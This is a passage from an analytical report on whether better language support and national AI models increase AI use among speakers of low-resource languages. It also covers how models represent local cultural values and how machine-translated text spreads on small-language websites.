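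When students changed language, they usually did so between messages. Only 1.6–3.2% of messages contained more than one language, so a chatbot for these students would mainly need to detect when the language changes from one message to the next. The chatbot they used didn't always do this. It answered one student's Papiamentu message in Spanish, and the student replied "Speak Papiamentu!" in English.

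The preference for English is hard to interpret. The English greeting may have encouraged it, and the students may have expected the chatbot's Papiamentu to be poor. Over 90% of them used AI at least weekly, so they had probably learned what works. They reported no clear difference in comfort between switching languages with a chatbot and with a person, but their answers to the two questions were too inconsistent to be conclusive. The study was also small, and university students who know four languages have alternatives that many other Creole speakers lack.

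### Keyboards, fonts and spelling

Many languages face obstacles long before anyone trains a model. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a Stanford paper by Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, estimates that over 6,000 of the world's more than 7,000 living languages lack full support on ordinary devices and in common software.

A language first needs all its characters to be in Unicode, the international standard that gives every character a number. Otherwise, a phone can't reliably store or send the text. The language then needs a font to display the characters and a keyboard to type them. Developers also need local formats for dates, numbers and plurals before they can translate software menus properly.

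The 6,000 languages differ in how much digital support they have. Pava and colleagues list 3,996 that show no sign of digital support and 3,304 that have only some digital content or encoding tools. These add up to 7,300, more than the estimate of 6,000, so the numbers are best read as rough. A language written in ordinary Latin letters may be easy to type but have no spell-checker, while one with its own script may be impossible to type.

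Device support and training data don't always go together. Mongolian has a fair amount of training text, but its traditional script still has encoding problems, which a new language model would do little to fix. Welsh has much less text but good tools, thanks to government support, so it would gain little from a new keyboard.

Spelling matters because a model learns from repeated words. Curaçao's Papiamentu and Aruba's Papiamento sound very similar, but Curaçao spells words by their sound and Aruba by their origin. Bush and colleagues point out that the two spelling systems divide an already small body of text. A common standard would help developers, but spelling is part of each island's identity, and the people who use these spellings should decide whether the benefit is worth the change.

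Some communities don't want a written form of their language. Researchers are developing speech systems that learn from recordings without transcripts. These systems could eventually let people use a spoken-only language with a computer, though building them would still require speakers willing to provide recordings.

### Systems that cover a thousand languages

Speech and translation systems provide the best evidence against pessimism about the languages that national models leave out. Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech covers more than 1,000 languages, compared with about 100 for OpenAI's Whisper. Pava and colleagues report that systems like Meta's can extend to languages absent from their training data. Some speech synthesis systems need as little as five minutes of recordings in a new language. In 2022, Meta built a system that translates speech in Hokkien, a mainly oral Chinese language,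 directly into spoken English.

These systems can reach languages that no national programme is likely to fund soon. They also reduce the work of producing data. Transcribing one minute of speech by hand can take an hour, and even an unreliable system can help by producing a rough transcript for a speaker to correct.

Pava and colleagues warn that tools for poorly supported languages often perform badly and that institutions hesitate to adopt them. Olofsson cites a test of 517 African languages that found a large performance gap between English and most of them, including widely spoken ones such as Hausa. In another test, models' refusals of harmful requests fell by more than half in some West African languages.

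There is much less evidence about users' own experience. Bush and colleagues cite earlier research in which multilingual people avoided languages they didn't expect a system to understand and changed how they spoke after it failed. If users switch to English, a company may conclude from its usage figures that nobody wants the smaller language, when the problem is poor quality.

Developers often can't check how well a model works in languages that few models cover. Occhini and colleagues searched computational linguistics papers for tests in each language. When they ranked languages by number of models, the chance of finding at least one test fell below 50% at about the 196th language. Their search missed tests published elsewhere, but a system that covers 1,000 languages almost certainly includes hundreds for which nobody has published an independent test.

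## Whether better language support leads more people to use AI

People use AI less in countries whose main language has little online text, and use has grown unusually fast in South Korea and Japan since global models improved in Korean and Japanese. Both findings suggest that better language support brings in new users. But countries with little online text also tend to be poorer and have less internet access, and South Korea and Japan changed in other ways at the same time. There is even less evidence on national models, because most AI users use a global model.

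### AI use in countries with low-resource languages

In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries with a low-resource main language, compared with 21.3% elsewhere, according to *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at Microsoft and used the company's estimates for 147 economies. They classified languages by how much web text each has and gave each country the class of its dominant language, which GPT-5 identified from the CIA World Factbook. Laos and Mongolia count as low-resource, South Korea and India as mid-resource, and Japan as high-resource.

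Part of this gap has nothing to do with language. Misra and colleagues therefore controlled for income per person, access to electricity, internet use and age structure. They also gave more weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource ones. If e is a country's estimated probability of having a low-resource main language, given its income and the other factors, a comparison country gets the weight

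w = e / (1 − e)

A country with an e of 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with an e of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.11. The first, probably a poor country, counts 36 times as much as the second.

In this analysis, 10.0% of people in low-resource-language countries used AI, while the model predicted that 12.1% would have if their languages had been better resourced, a difference of 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8). In a country with 50 million working-age people, that is about a million users. The 2.1-point difference is less than a fifth of the raw gap of 11.4 points, so differences in income, infrastructure and age can account for most of the raw gap.

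### How reliable the estimate is

The weighting makes the comparison fairer but less precise, because a few countries carry most of the weight. The comparison group is worth only about 21 equally weighted countries. Misra and colleagues also tried three other methods:

| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression (main estimate) | −2.07 | −3.76 to −0.38 |
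| Weighting alone | −2.32 | −3.89 to −0.75 |
| Weighting plus a separate outcome model | −1.69 | −3.48 to 0.09 |
| Ordinary regression | −1.88 | −3.77 to 0.01 |

Two of the four intervals barely include zero. The estimates are close together, but they all use the same countries and controls, so any error in either would affect all four.

The controls leave out education, which is one likely source of error. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024) found that AI use was strongly correlated with a country's human capital and English proficiency as well as its income. If people in low-resource-language countries have less schooling than people in equally rich countries elsewhere, the estimated effect of language includes part of the effect of schooling.

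The country labels are another problem. Nigeria and Kenya count as high-resource because of English, although many people there mainly speak other languages. Ghana, where English is also the official language, counts as low-resource. So does Indonesia, even though the paper lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language. South Africa is also labelled low-resource, but Davison (2026) reports in *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind* that 23.1% of its working-age population used AI in early 2026, the highest share of any African country measured.

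Random labelling errors would make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap could be larger than 2.1 points. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps. But with so few effective comparison countries, the label given to a single country can affect the estimate. Nigeria and Kenya probably have large weights, since their incomes and infrastructure resemble those of many low-resource-language countries.

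The gap was 1.2 points in 2024, with an interval that included zero. A direct test found no significant change in the gap over the year, although the estimate nearly doubled. One year is a short period, and the interval for the change was wide enough to include a meaningful shift in either direction.

Misra and colleagues conclude that building better training data is the only solution, but their regression doesn't test this or any other remedy. Zamir and Hamidouche, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on BYOL, which used translation through English as a partial workaround for Inuktitut.

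### The languages early users chose

People who do use AI may choose English because AI works better in it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined which languages people wrote in, using 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. The sample included 54,841 users from 227 countries and territories, capped at 250 users per country or territory and 20 conversations per user. Each user had at least five conversations, so the sample leaves out people who tried the chatbot once or twice and gave up.

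In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knows English, but in Asia, Oceania and Africa it was larger. Languages in which models scored below about 65 on MMLU-ProX, the translated exam, were typically less than a hundredth as common as English. Above that score, use tended to rise with performance. The average score across 15 models was 64.6 for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for those of Africa. African languages hardly appeared in the conversations.

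The Center for Global Development points out that early users in low-income countries are often wealthy people who speak an international language. This could explain some of the use of English with chatbots. Such users in Nigeria would write a lot of English even if the chatbot had perfect Yoruba. But early users in Germany probably also know more English than the average German, and Europeans still tended to write in their own languages. The quality of the models in each language is a plausible reason for the difference.

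Schoolwork is another possible reason. It was the most common purpose in most countries, especially in poor ones. The share of users who mainly asked about schoolwork had a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per person, where −1 would mean that every richer country had a lower share. For leisure, the correlation was 0.69. Students who have to hand in essays in English have a good reason to ask for help in English, however well a model writes in their home language.

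The score of 65 is also only a rough threshold. Daepp and Slaughter estimated it from a smoothed curve through no more than 29 languages, and it is an average over a particular set of models. A ministry couldn't expect Zulu speakers to start using a new model just because it scores 66 in Zulu.

The sampling may have produced part of the pattern. Each country supplied at most 250 users, so a language confined to one country could have only about 250, while Spanish speakers could come from some 20 countries. If half of all users wrote mainly in English, 1% of them would be 274 users, more than Japan could supply. Languages of former European empires therefore had an advantage in the count, and most of them also have high scores. Arabic is harder to explain this way, because it has official status in more than 20 countries and was still rare.

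Early research on the internet found that disadvantaged people used it more for entertainment and less for learning and work, a pattern known as the second-level digital divide. The high share of schoolwork in AI conversations from poor countries is the opposite of this pattern. That could be good news, but students may have been the first to adopt AI in these countries, and workers elsewhere may have moved to paid chatbots. The conversations also don't show whether students learned anything or just copied the answers.

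### Growth in South Korea and Japan

Microsoft also publishes regular estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. It calculates them from anonymous data on its products, then adjusts for internet access, population, and the market shares of devices and operating systems. In the first quarter of 2026, the share was 43% higher in South Korea and 34% higher in Japan than in the first half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

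The September 2026 edition extends the series to the second quarter of 2026. The latest figures below come from Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, from RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026) and, for Japan and the United States, from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Most of the starting figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The starting figures for Japan and Thailand are calculated from their growth rates.

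| Place | First half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Increase (points) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 40.6% | 14.7 | 57% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 73.3% | 13.9 | 23% |
| France | 40.9% | 49.6% | 8.7 | 21% |
| Japan | 16.8% | 24.7% | 7.9 | 47% |
| United States | 26.3% | 33.0% | 6.7 | 25% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 13.4% | 4.3 | 47% |
| World | 15.1% | 18.8% | 3.7 | 25% |

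South Korea stands out in both growth rate and percentage-point increase. Japan's growth rate was nearly twice that of the United States, but its percentage-point increase was only slightly larger, and smaller than France's. Thailand gained fewer percentage points than the United States. Whether Asian countries are catching up therefore depends partly on which measure is used.

Microsoft lists AI models' improved Korean as one cause of the growth in South Korea's AI use. On the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Before GPT-4o, Koreans had good reason to find chatbots unreliable for drafting letters or summarising documents, so it makes sense that more of them would use better ones.

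But ChatGPT's image generator also became a craze in April 2025, when Koreans shared pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Microsoft says this introduced millions of people to AI. Turning a photo into a cartoon takes only a few words, so the same craze could have happened even if the model's Korean had been weak. Better Korean may have mattered more afterwards, by giving the new users a reason to keep using ChatGPT.

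The timing does little to separate the two causes. Microsoft says GPT-4o was released to all users in the same month as the craze, but its later report gives language scores for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. If that version was already good at Korean, the improvement came well before the rise in use. The government was also promoting AI during this period. It set up a national AI strategy committee in September 2025, passed a law on AI and brought AI into schools and public services.

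Japan's case has a similar problem. GPT-4o scored about 80% on MMLU questions in Japanese, up from 50% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and cut the gap with English from 20 points to 9. That improvement was complete by August 2024, but the largest quarterly increase in use that Microsoft highlights, 3.4 points, came in early 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did about as well in Japanese as in English on a harder version of the exam. People may take time to notice that a model has improved, but newer models were also better at reasoning and programming in any language, and by then Japan had new AI policies and a wider choice of AI services.

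The language explanation is still plausible. Large improvements in Korean and Japanese came before large increases in use, and they gave people an obvious reason to use AI more. But the national figures can't show how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

South Korea's free public chatbot hadn't launched by June 2026, so it can't have caused the increase in AI use up to then. Korean companies had released other models earlier, but *Global AI Adoption in 2025* focuses on ChatGPT in its account of the increase. The South Korean example is therefore a stronger argument for investing in better Korean-language support than for investing in Korean-owned models.

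### Laos, Mongolia and the wider gap

AI use also grew by 32% in Mongolia and 31% in Laos between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Misra and colleagues classify both countries' main languages as low-resource. The fast growth could mean that language matters less than expected, or that models have improved in Mongolian and Lao too.

The second explanation is plausible for Mongolian, since leading models did nearly as well in Mongolian as in English on Beibitkhan's small test. However, there are no earlier scores for comparison. Microsoft supports its argument with MMMLU, which doesn't include Mongolian, Lao or Thai. Many people in Laos also understand Thai, so improvements in the models' Thai may have helped them.

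High growth rates are also easier to reach from a low starting point. If use in a country rises from 8% to 10.5%, it grows by 31% but gains only 2.5 percentage points, half the United States' gain over the same period. Use also grew by about 25% in Russia and 26% in El Salvador, although models already handled Russian and Spanish well. Something other than new language support must explain most of the growth in those countries.

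The gap in AI use between the richer countries of the Global North and the poorer ones of the Global South widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in the first quarter of 2026 and 12.6 in the second. The relative gap hardly changed, because use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. The North's rate of use was 1.75 times the South's at the start and 1.78 times at the end. The Center for Global Development says the gap seemed to be shrinking in OpenAI's 2024–25 data on ChatGPT.

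Internet access explains much of this gap. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the North used AI, compared with 15.4% in the South. In the North, 90.1% of the population was online, compared with 65.7% in the South. If southern countries had northern levels of internet access and the same share of people online used AI as now, about 21% of their working-age people would use it, closing nearly half of the gap. The real effect might be smaller, because the newly connected would probably be poorer than those already online and use AI less.

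The North–South gap is also a poor measure of language's effect, because the South includes most of Latin America, where people speak well-supported languages. RYT9 reports that Microsoft blames the gap on limited electricity, internet access and digital skills. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* gives similar reasons, but also recommends adapting small, affordable AI tools to local languages.

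Most of these figures come from Microsoft, which has an interest in the answer. It promotes better local-language support within existing AI systems over separate national alternatives (Chang, 2026, *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data*). This isn't a reason to reject its data, but it makes outside evidence especially valuable. The World Bank found that chatbot use was higher in countries with better English, but use of other generative AI tools and the web in general was not necessarily higher. If English proficiency were only a sign of wealth or good internet access, use of all three should be higher in those countries. The result suggests that language affects chatbot use in particular, although it dates from when models were much weaker outside English.

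### Which models people use

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), an update of the 2024 study, found that ChatGPT received 77% of visits to the 60 most popular generative AI websites in April 2025. It also found that tools from outside the United States depend heavily on users near home. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, got 69% of its visits from Europe, and Chinese tools such as Doubao got over 90% from China.

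Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that regions favour home-grown tools. The percentages show where a tool's visitors live, but not how many people in a region choose it. Suppose a national chatbot gets a million visits a month, 900,000 of them from its own country, and people in that country make 100 million visits a month to AI websites. Then 90% of the chatbot's visits are domestic, but it has less than 1% of the domestic market. China is a different case, because US services face restrictions there.

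Counts of website visits also leave out models that run inside other products, so they understate the use of national models, perhaps by a lot. A national model may be useful in a government office or a bank without attracting any visitors of its own, as with the Swiss canton of Ticino's translation tool.

DeepSeek's spread in Africa shows how much price and distribution can matter. Microsoft estimates that people there use the Chinese chatbot two to four times as much as people in other regions. It wasn't built specially for African languages, but it is free, and Chinese companies such as Huawei have promoted it there through partnerships. Some of its users may have switched from ChatGPT, though, so its popularity isn't a measure of how many people it brought to AI for the first time.

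None of these studies measures how many people used AI before and after the release of a national model, so they can't show whether such a model increased use. Even reliable user numbers for a national chatbot would not be enough, because some of those users may have switched from ChatGPT and so were already using AI.

### Farming, health and schooling

Small trials can include people whom national statistics tend to miss. In *Kissan-Dost* (2026), farmers received advice through WhatsApp from a chatbot connected to sensors in their fields. One message warned that soil moisture had fallen to 30%, too low for cotton, and that the farmer should water by the next evening because no rain was expected. Each site had 15 days of observation, followed by 15 days with an online dashboard and 15 days with the chatbot. Farmers had largely stopped using the dashboard by its second week but used the chatbot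 almost every day.

The trial didn't isolate the effect of language. A message in a farmer's own language is easier to act on than a chart, but the chatbot also used a familiar app, sent alerts unprompted and gave a clear instruction. Farmers at every site used it last, so the weather or the stage of the crop could have made advice more useful by then. Fifteen days is also too short to tell whether farmers kept using it once the novelty wore off.

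WhatsApp has also been helpful in other farming projects, especially for younger farmers. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that telephone lines were essential for reaching women and older people. Even in Hindi, which is generally well supported, language tools made errors with cases that are common in farming but rare elsewhere. A general Hindi benchmark could easily miss these errors.

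*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes a chatbot that plays a patient so that community health workers in rural India can practise difficult conversations. The 20 workers in the study reacted favourably, and one said she had answered as she would when talking to women in her village. But each tried it only once, with researchers present, and network problems disrupted four of the sessions. The researchers warn that this enthusiasm may not lead to regular use, since few of the workers actively used another digital tool they already knew about.

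Two workers also suggested playing the chatbot's voice to family members who resisted health advice. A fluent local voice could make even incorrect advice more persuasive, so better language support can increase the harm from a model's mistakes.

The best sign of demand in schooling comes from Sierra Leone, where a group of teachers used a custom chatbot more often than web search, according to the Center for Global Development. They mostly looked up facts, but also asked for lesson plans and for help with insurance claims, students and supervisors. English is the country's official language, so this is better evidence of the value of a suitable service than of the effect of adding a local language.

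These projects show that people will use AI services made for their circumstances, at least for a while. They don't compare a national model with a global one in the same language, or measure whether users' harvests, health or exam results improved.

### What English is still worth

Even a chatbot that works well in Hindi doesn't give a farmer the other benefits of knowing English. *LLMersion* (2026) cites research from 2013 which found that men in India who spoke fluent English earned 34% more per hour than men who spoke none, and those who spoke some earned 13% more. The benefit of fluency was about as large as that of finishing secondary school.

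Language requirements can also widen gaps in education. *LLMersion* describes a study of 16 million applicants to Chinese universities during the gradual introduction of a listening test in the English section of the entrance exam. Rural students fell by about two percentile ranks in English, and the gap in university access between rural and urban students grew by roughly 30%. The researchers think this is because listening and speaking take practice outside school, which poorer families can't easily afford.

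AI could reduce these differences by giving people cheap English practice at home, which is the aim of *LLMersion*. It could also do some tasks that now require English, such as writing an email to a foreign customer. Neither the Indian nor the Chinese research tested this. A worker who relies on a chatbot for emails may still struggle in an interview in English.

Scientists already use AI to overcome the language barrier. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the share rose by 2 percentage points more in papers from non-English-speaking countries than in papers from English-speaking countries. Software that detects AI text is fallible and might mistake non-native writers' English for a chatbot's. But a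 constant bias of this kind can't explain the result, because before ChatGPT's release the software flagged slightly more sentences in papers from English-speaking countries.

Demand for AI in a non-English-speaking country is partly demand for good English. A Korean researcher, for example, may want to explain an idea in Korean and get an English abstract back. A national model that improved in Korean but got worse in English could lose this user to a global model, so developers have a practical reason to keep plenty of English in the training text.

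### How to test the effect of a national model

AI use tends to be higher in countries whose languages are better supported, and evidence from South Korea and Japan makes it plausible that better support increases use. Whether a national model attracts users whom a global model would not is a separate question. South Korea's new chatbot offers a chance to study it, but simply comparing use before and after the launch would be misleading, because the share of Koreans who use AI was already rising by 3.5 percentage points a quarter.

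Researchers could subtract the change in a similar country without a launch:

effect = (Korea after − Korea before) − (Japan after − Japan before)

This method works only if AI use would have grown equally fast in both countries without the service. In the second quarter of 2026, use grew by 3.5 points in South Korea and 2.2 in Japan, so the formula would have given a false effect of 1.3 points before the service existed. Researchers would have to adjust for that difference.

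Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of better models as a natural experiment. AI companies could help by publishing how many requests they get in each language and country, as the Center for Global Development proposes, along with how often users give up. A jump in Odia conversations soon after a model improved in Odia, with no similar jump in other Indian languages, would be much stronger evidence than a rise in India's total use.

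A randomised trial could separate the effect of language from that of national ownership. Researchers could randomly assign Odia speakers to a national model in Odia, a global model in Odia or a global model in English, all through the same app at the same price. Comparing the two global groups would show the effect of language, and comparing the two Odia groups would show what the national model adds. The trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regular use from 10% to 12.1%, the gap that Misra and colleagues estimate. It should also run for months and measure harvests, health or learning, because frequent chatbot use doesn't guarantee improvements in any of them.

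## What uneven language coverage does to cultures and who controls the data

Better language support may bring more people to AI, but the models they use were trained mainly on English text. These models may default to American or European values and make people's writing more American. They may also produce poor translations that end up on websites in small languages. Researchers have found signs of all these effects, but much less evidence that national models avoid them.

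### Online text and a society's values

GPT-4o reproduces a society's values more accurately when the society's language has many websites. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, compared the model's answers with those of 29,590 people in the World Values Survey. They used 94 questions on subjects such as religion, migration and politics, for 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Kenya and Swahili. The model got each question in the local language and had to answer as a citizen of the country would. The researchers averaged three answers and counted an error if

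|model's answer − survey average| / survey average ≥ 0.5

If Kenyans averaged 8 on a ten-point scale and the model answered 4, that counted as an error. The error rate was more than five times as high in the languages with the fewest websites as in those with the most.

A language's share of websites, on a logarithmic scale, explained 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. Both models tended to make fewer errors for languages with a larger share of websites. This doesn't establish that more online text reduces errors, because countries with few websites also tend to be poorer and have less schooling, and the study didn't control for either. Some errors may also reflect trouble interpreting questions in languages the model handles poorly.

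The error measure adds some doubt. Answering 3 when the survey average is 2 counts as an error, but answering 5 when the average is 8 does not, so a country whose people tend to choose low numbers can get a high error rate from small misses. Kazemi and colleagues also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate even though it has more websites than Korean. Including it would probably have weakened the correlation.

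The gap between low-resource and high-resource languages narrowed by about 10 percentage points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. But part of that change came from GPT-4o making more errors in high-resource languages, especially English, so the fall from 72% to 44% isn't purely an improvement.

### Newer models in 40 countries

Newer models describe most countries' values fairly well if the user names the country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four such models to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the same survey. The answers placed each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality.

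Countries lie an average of 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and each country's latest survey result, and how many years out of date the answers were.

| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Years behind the latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 |
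| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 |

Naming the country in the prompt removed roughly two-thirds of the error. But a Jordanian who asks how to settle a family quarrel may not think to mention Jordan, and may get advice based on the model's default values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the default values of five earlier GPT models were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country improved the later versions' answers for 71–81% of countries, but didn't entirely remove the Western default.

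A shortage of text can't explain all the remaining errors. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries that the models placed least accurately, and Japanese and Korean are both well-resourced languages. Iran had the smallest error.

The models were also poor at describing change. In the ten countries where public opinion moved steadily in one direction, they captured only 45–68% of the movement, depending on the model. Opinion clearly reversed direction in six countries, but the models reproduced the reversal in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. Telling a model the year hardly helped. A charity that used one of these models to plan a campaign on women's rights might be addressing public opinion as it was five years earlier.

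### Writing with an American assistant

A model can also influence people who never ask it about values. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to see suggestions from GPT-4o in grey as they typed. The others wrote without help.

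To compare two essays, the researchers converted each into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and style. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher for more similar texts. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The effect size (the difference divided by the standard deviation) was 0.44, which is small to moderate.

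Some of this convergence is unsurprising, because GPT-4o supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans', and people who copy from the same source will sound more alike. A better test is to compare people who had suggestions with people from the other country who had none. Suggestions had small effects in both directions, but they moved the Indians towards the Americans' natural style (an effect of 0.22) more than they moved the Americans towards the Indians' (0.12).

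A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails, which rarely mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time in the group with suggestions, so most of the detectable difference in the emails had disappeared. The suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries, so grammar corrections don't explain the drop in accuracy.

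The suggestions also changed the content of the essays. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. Three Indians with suggestions wrote about sushi, and none without them did. Indians who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those with suggestions more often wrote about family gatherings and gifts. However, few people changed their choice of festival. Christmas appeared in 12.5% of the Indians' essays without suggestions and 13.9% with them.

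Indians also benefited less from each suggestion they accepted and had to edit suggestions more often. They still finished 35% faster than Indians without suggestions, compared with a 30% speedup for Americans, so the suggestions helped them despite the cultural loss.

The results are less certain than their statistics imply. The similarity score for essays written without suggestions comes from 2,784 pairs of essays by only 53 people, so the pairs aren't independent. The participants also wrote in English on a site for paid online tasks, about subjects chosen to bring out cultural differences. The study doesn't show whether people keep the new style when they write without help, or whether Hindi writing changes in the same way. An Indian model might suggest Diwali first, but it could also push a Tamil or Naga writer towards a standard northern Indian style.

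### Machine-written pages in small languages

Poor machine translation is easy to publish in a language that few editors can read. Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia partly for this reason. According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed over two decades, although about 60,000 people speak the language. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

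Other small Wikipedias also have many articles that took people little or no effort to write. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) found that 44 of the 106 Swahili articles it checked (41.5%) came from a translation tool or showed signs of heavy bot editing. The figure was 15% for Hindi and no more than 7% for most European languages. Translation tools and bots can produce accurate articles, so these figures don't measure quality.

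Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, looked for low-quality text in all of the more than 340 active Wikipedias except English. Removing text in the wrong script, then exact duplicates, then near-duplicates eliminated 29% of all articles. The Yoruba Wikipedia lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles as exact duplicates, many consisting of a single word meaning "reference". The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles, 80% of them near-duplicates. Joshi and colleagues' classes, which use Wikipedia page counts, can therefore make a language look much better resourced than it is.

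Small Wikipedias can be good. Tatariya and colleagues placed 113 languages from Joshi and colleagues' bottom two classes in the best of four quality groups. Dedicated editors are probably the reason for this quality. But Tatariya and colleagues' filters don't catch a badly translated article if it is unlike any other, so some of these Wikipedias may be worse than their ranking suggests.

The wider web has the same problem. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) is based on 6.4 billion sentences that appear online in two or more of 90 languages. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations tended to be, which suggests machine translation. Many of the most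 widely translated sentences came from low-quality English articles, such as tips for new boat owners, that publishers had probably translated in bulk to earn advertising money.

The quality scores come only from English, French, German, Japanese and Chinese, so the conclusion about smaller languages is indirect. The web pages also date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

AI has since produced far more text, but mostly in English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how many pages in Common Crawl, the web archive, contain text that AI wrote or edited throughout. Its figures imply that about 33% of English-only pages and 20% of bilingual pages did in August 2026, up from about 3% and 0.5% in February 2023. AI-text detection software works too unevenly across languages to give a figure for Yoruba or Greenlandic.

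### Whether bad text makes the next models worse

Some fear a loop in which a model writes poor Greenlandic, someone publishes it, developers train on it, and the next model writes even worse Greenlandic. There is good evidence that people publish poor text, and developers do train on Wikipedia and Common Crawl. It is harder to show that models get worse as a result.

Tatariya and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that poor text can do harm and that developers can remove some of it with little effort. They trained models on filtered and unfiltered Wikipedia text, and the models trained on filtered text generally performed as well or better, with the largest gains in the languages with the worst Wikipedias. However, the filters mostly removed duplicates and templates, not bad translations.

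*Position* (2026), a paper on the threat model collapse poses to small communities, simulated training on a model's own output and found that low-resource languages changed the most. The simulation was preliminary, and the paper calls the effect on real multilingual models an open question. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research arguing that collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be milder in realistic training. Nobody seems to have followed one language through several generations of models to measure the whole loop.

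AI-generated text might even help if developers check it. *BhashaKritika* (2025) reports on a 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 15 billion tokens of web text in Indian languages. Further training on synthetic text worked about as well as repeating the web text. But this is weak evidence, because both versions scored close to what guessing would earn, such as 23.5% and 23.6% on the MILU benchmark, and scores that low can't show which text is better.

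Developers now deliberately produce translated text in huge quantities. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all translated from one English collection of 100 billion tokens. For some of the smallest of these languages, the translated text is more than ten times the size of the largest comparable collection of original text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a similar collection for 22 Indian languages, with automatic quality checks and human review of selected text.

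Such checks can prevent the nonsense that filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia. But *MultiSynt/MT* acknowledges that translated text keeps its English frame of reference. A model trained on this text could write fluent Latvian and still answer questions about Thanksgiving better than questions about Latvian midsummer.

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite danger. Only languages that already have capable models can get plenty of good synthetic text, so the gap between them and other languages grows. Models that grade other models' answers are probably also less reliable in small languages, so a developer might not notice that the synthetic text is poor.

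### Local training and Western bias

National models are meant to avoid many of these problems. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such projects need, has said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history", as Chae and colleagues report.

The best-known evidence against this claim is a 2024 study by Naous and others, which Chae and colleagues summarise. The study found that even models trained only on Arabic text showed Western biases. Arabic text has Western influences because Arabic speakers also write about Hollywood films and European football, and Arabic websites carry translated articles. If these subjects take up much of what people write online, a model will learn to treat them as normal.

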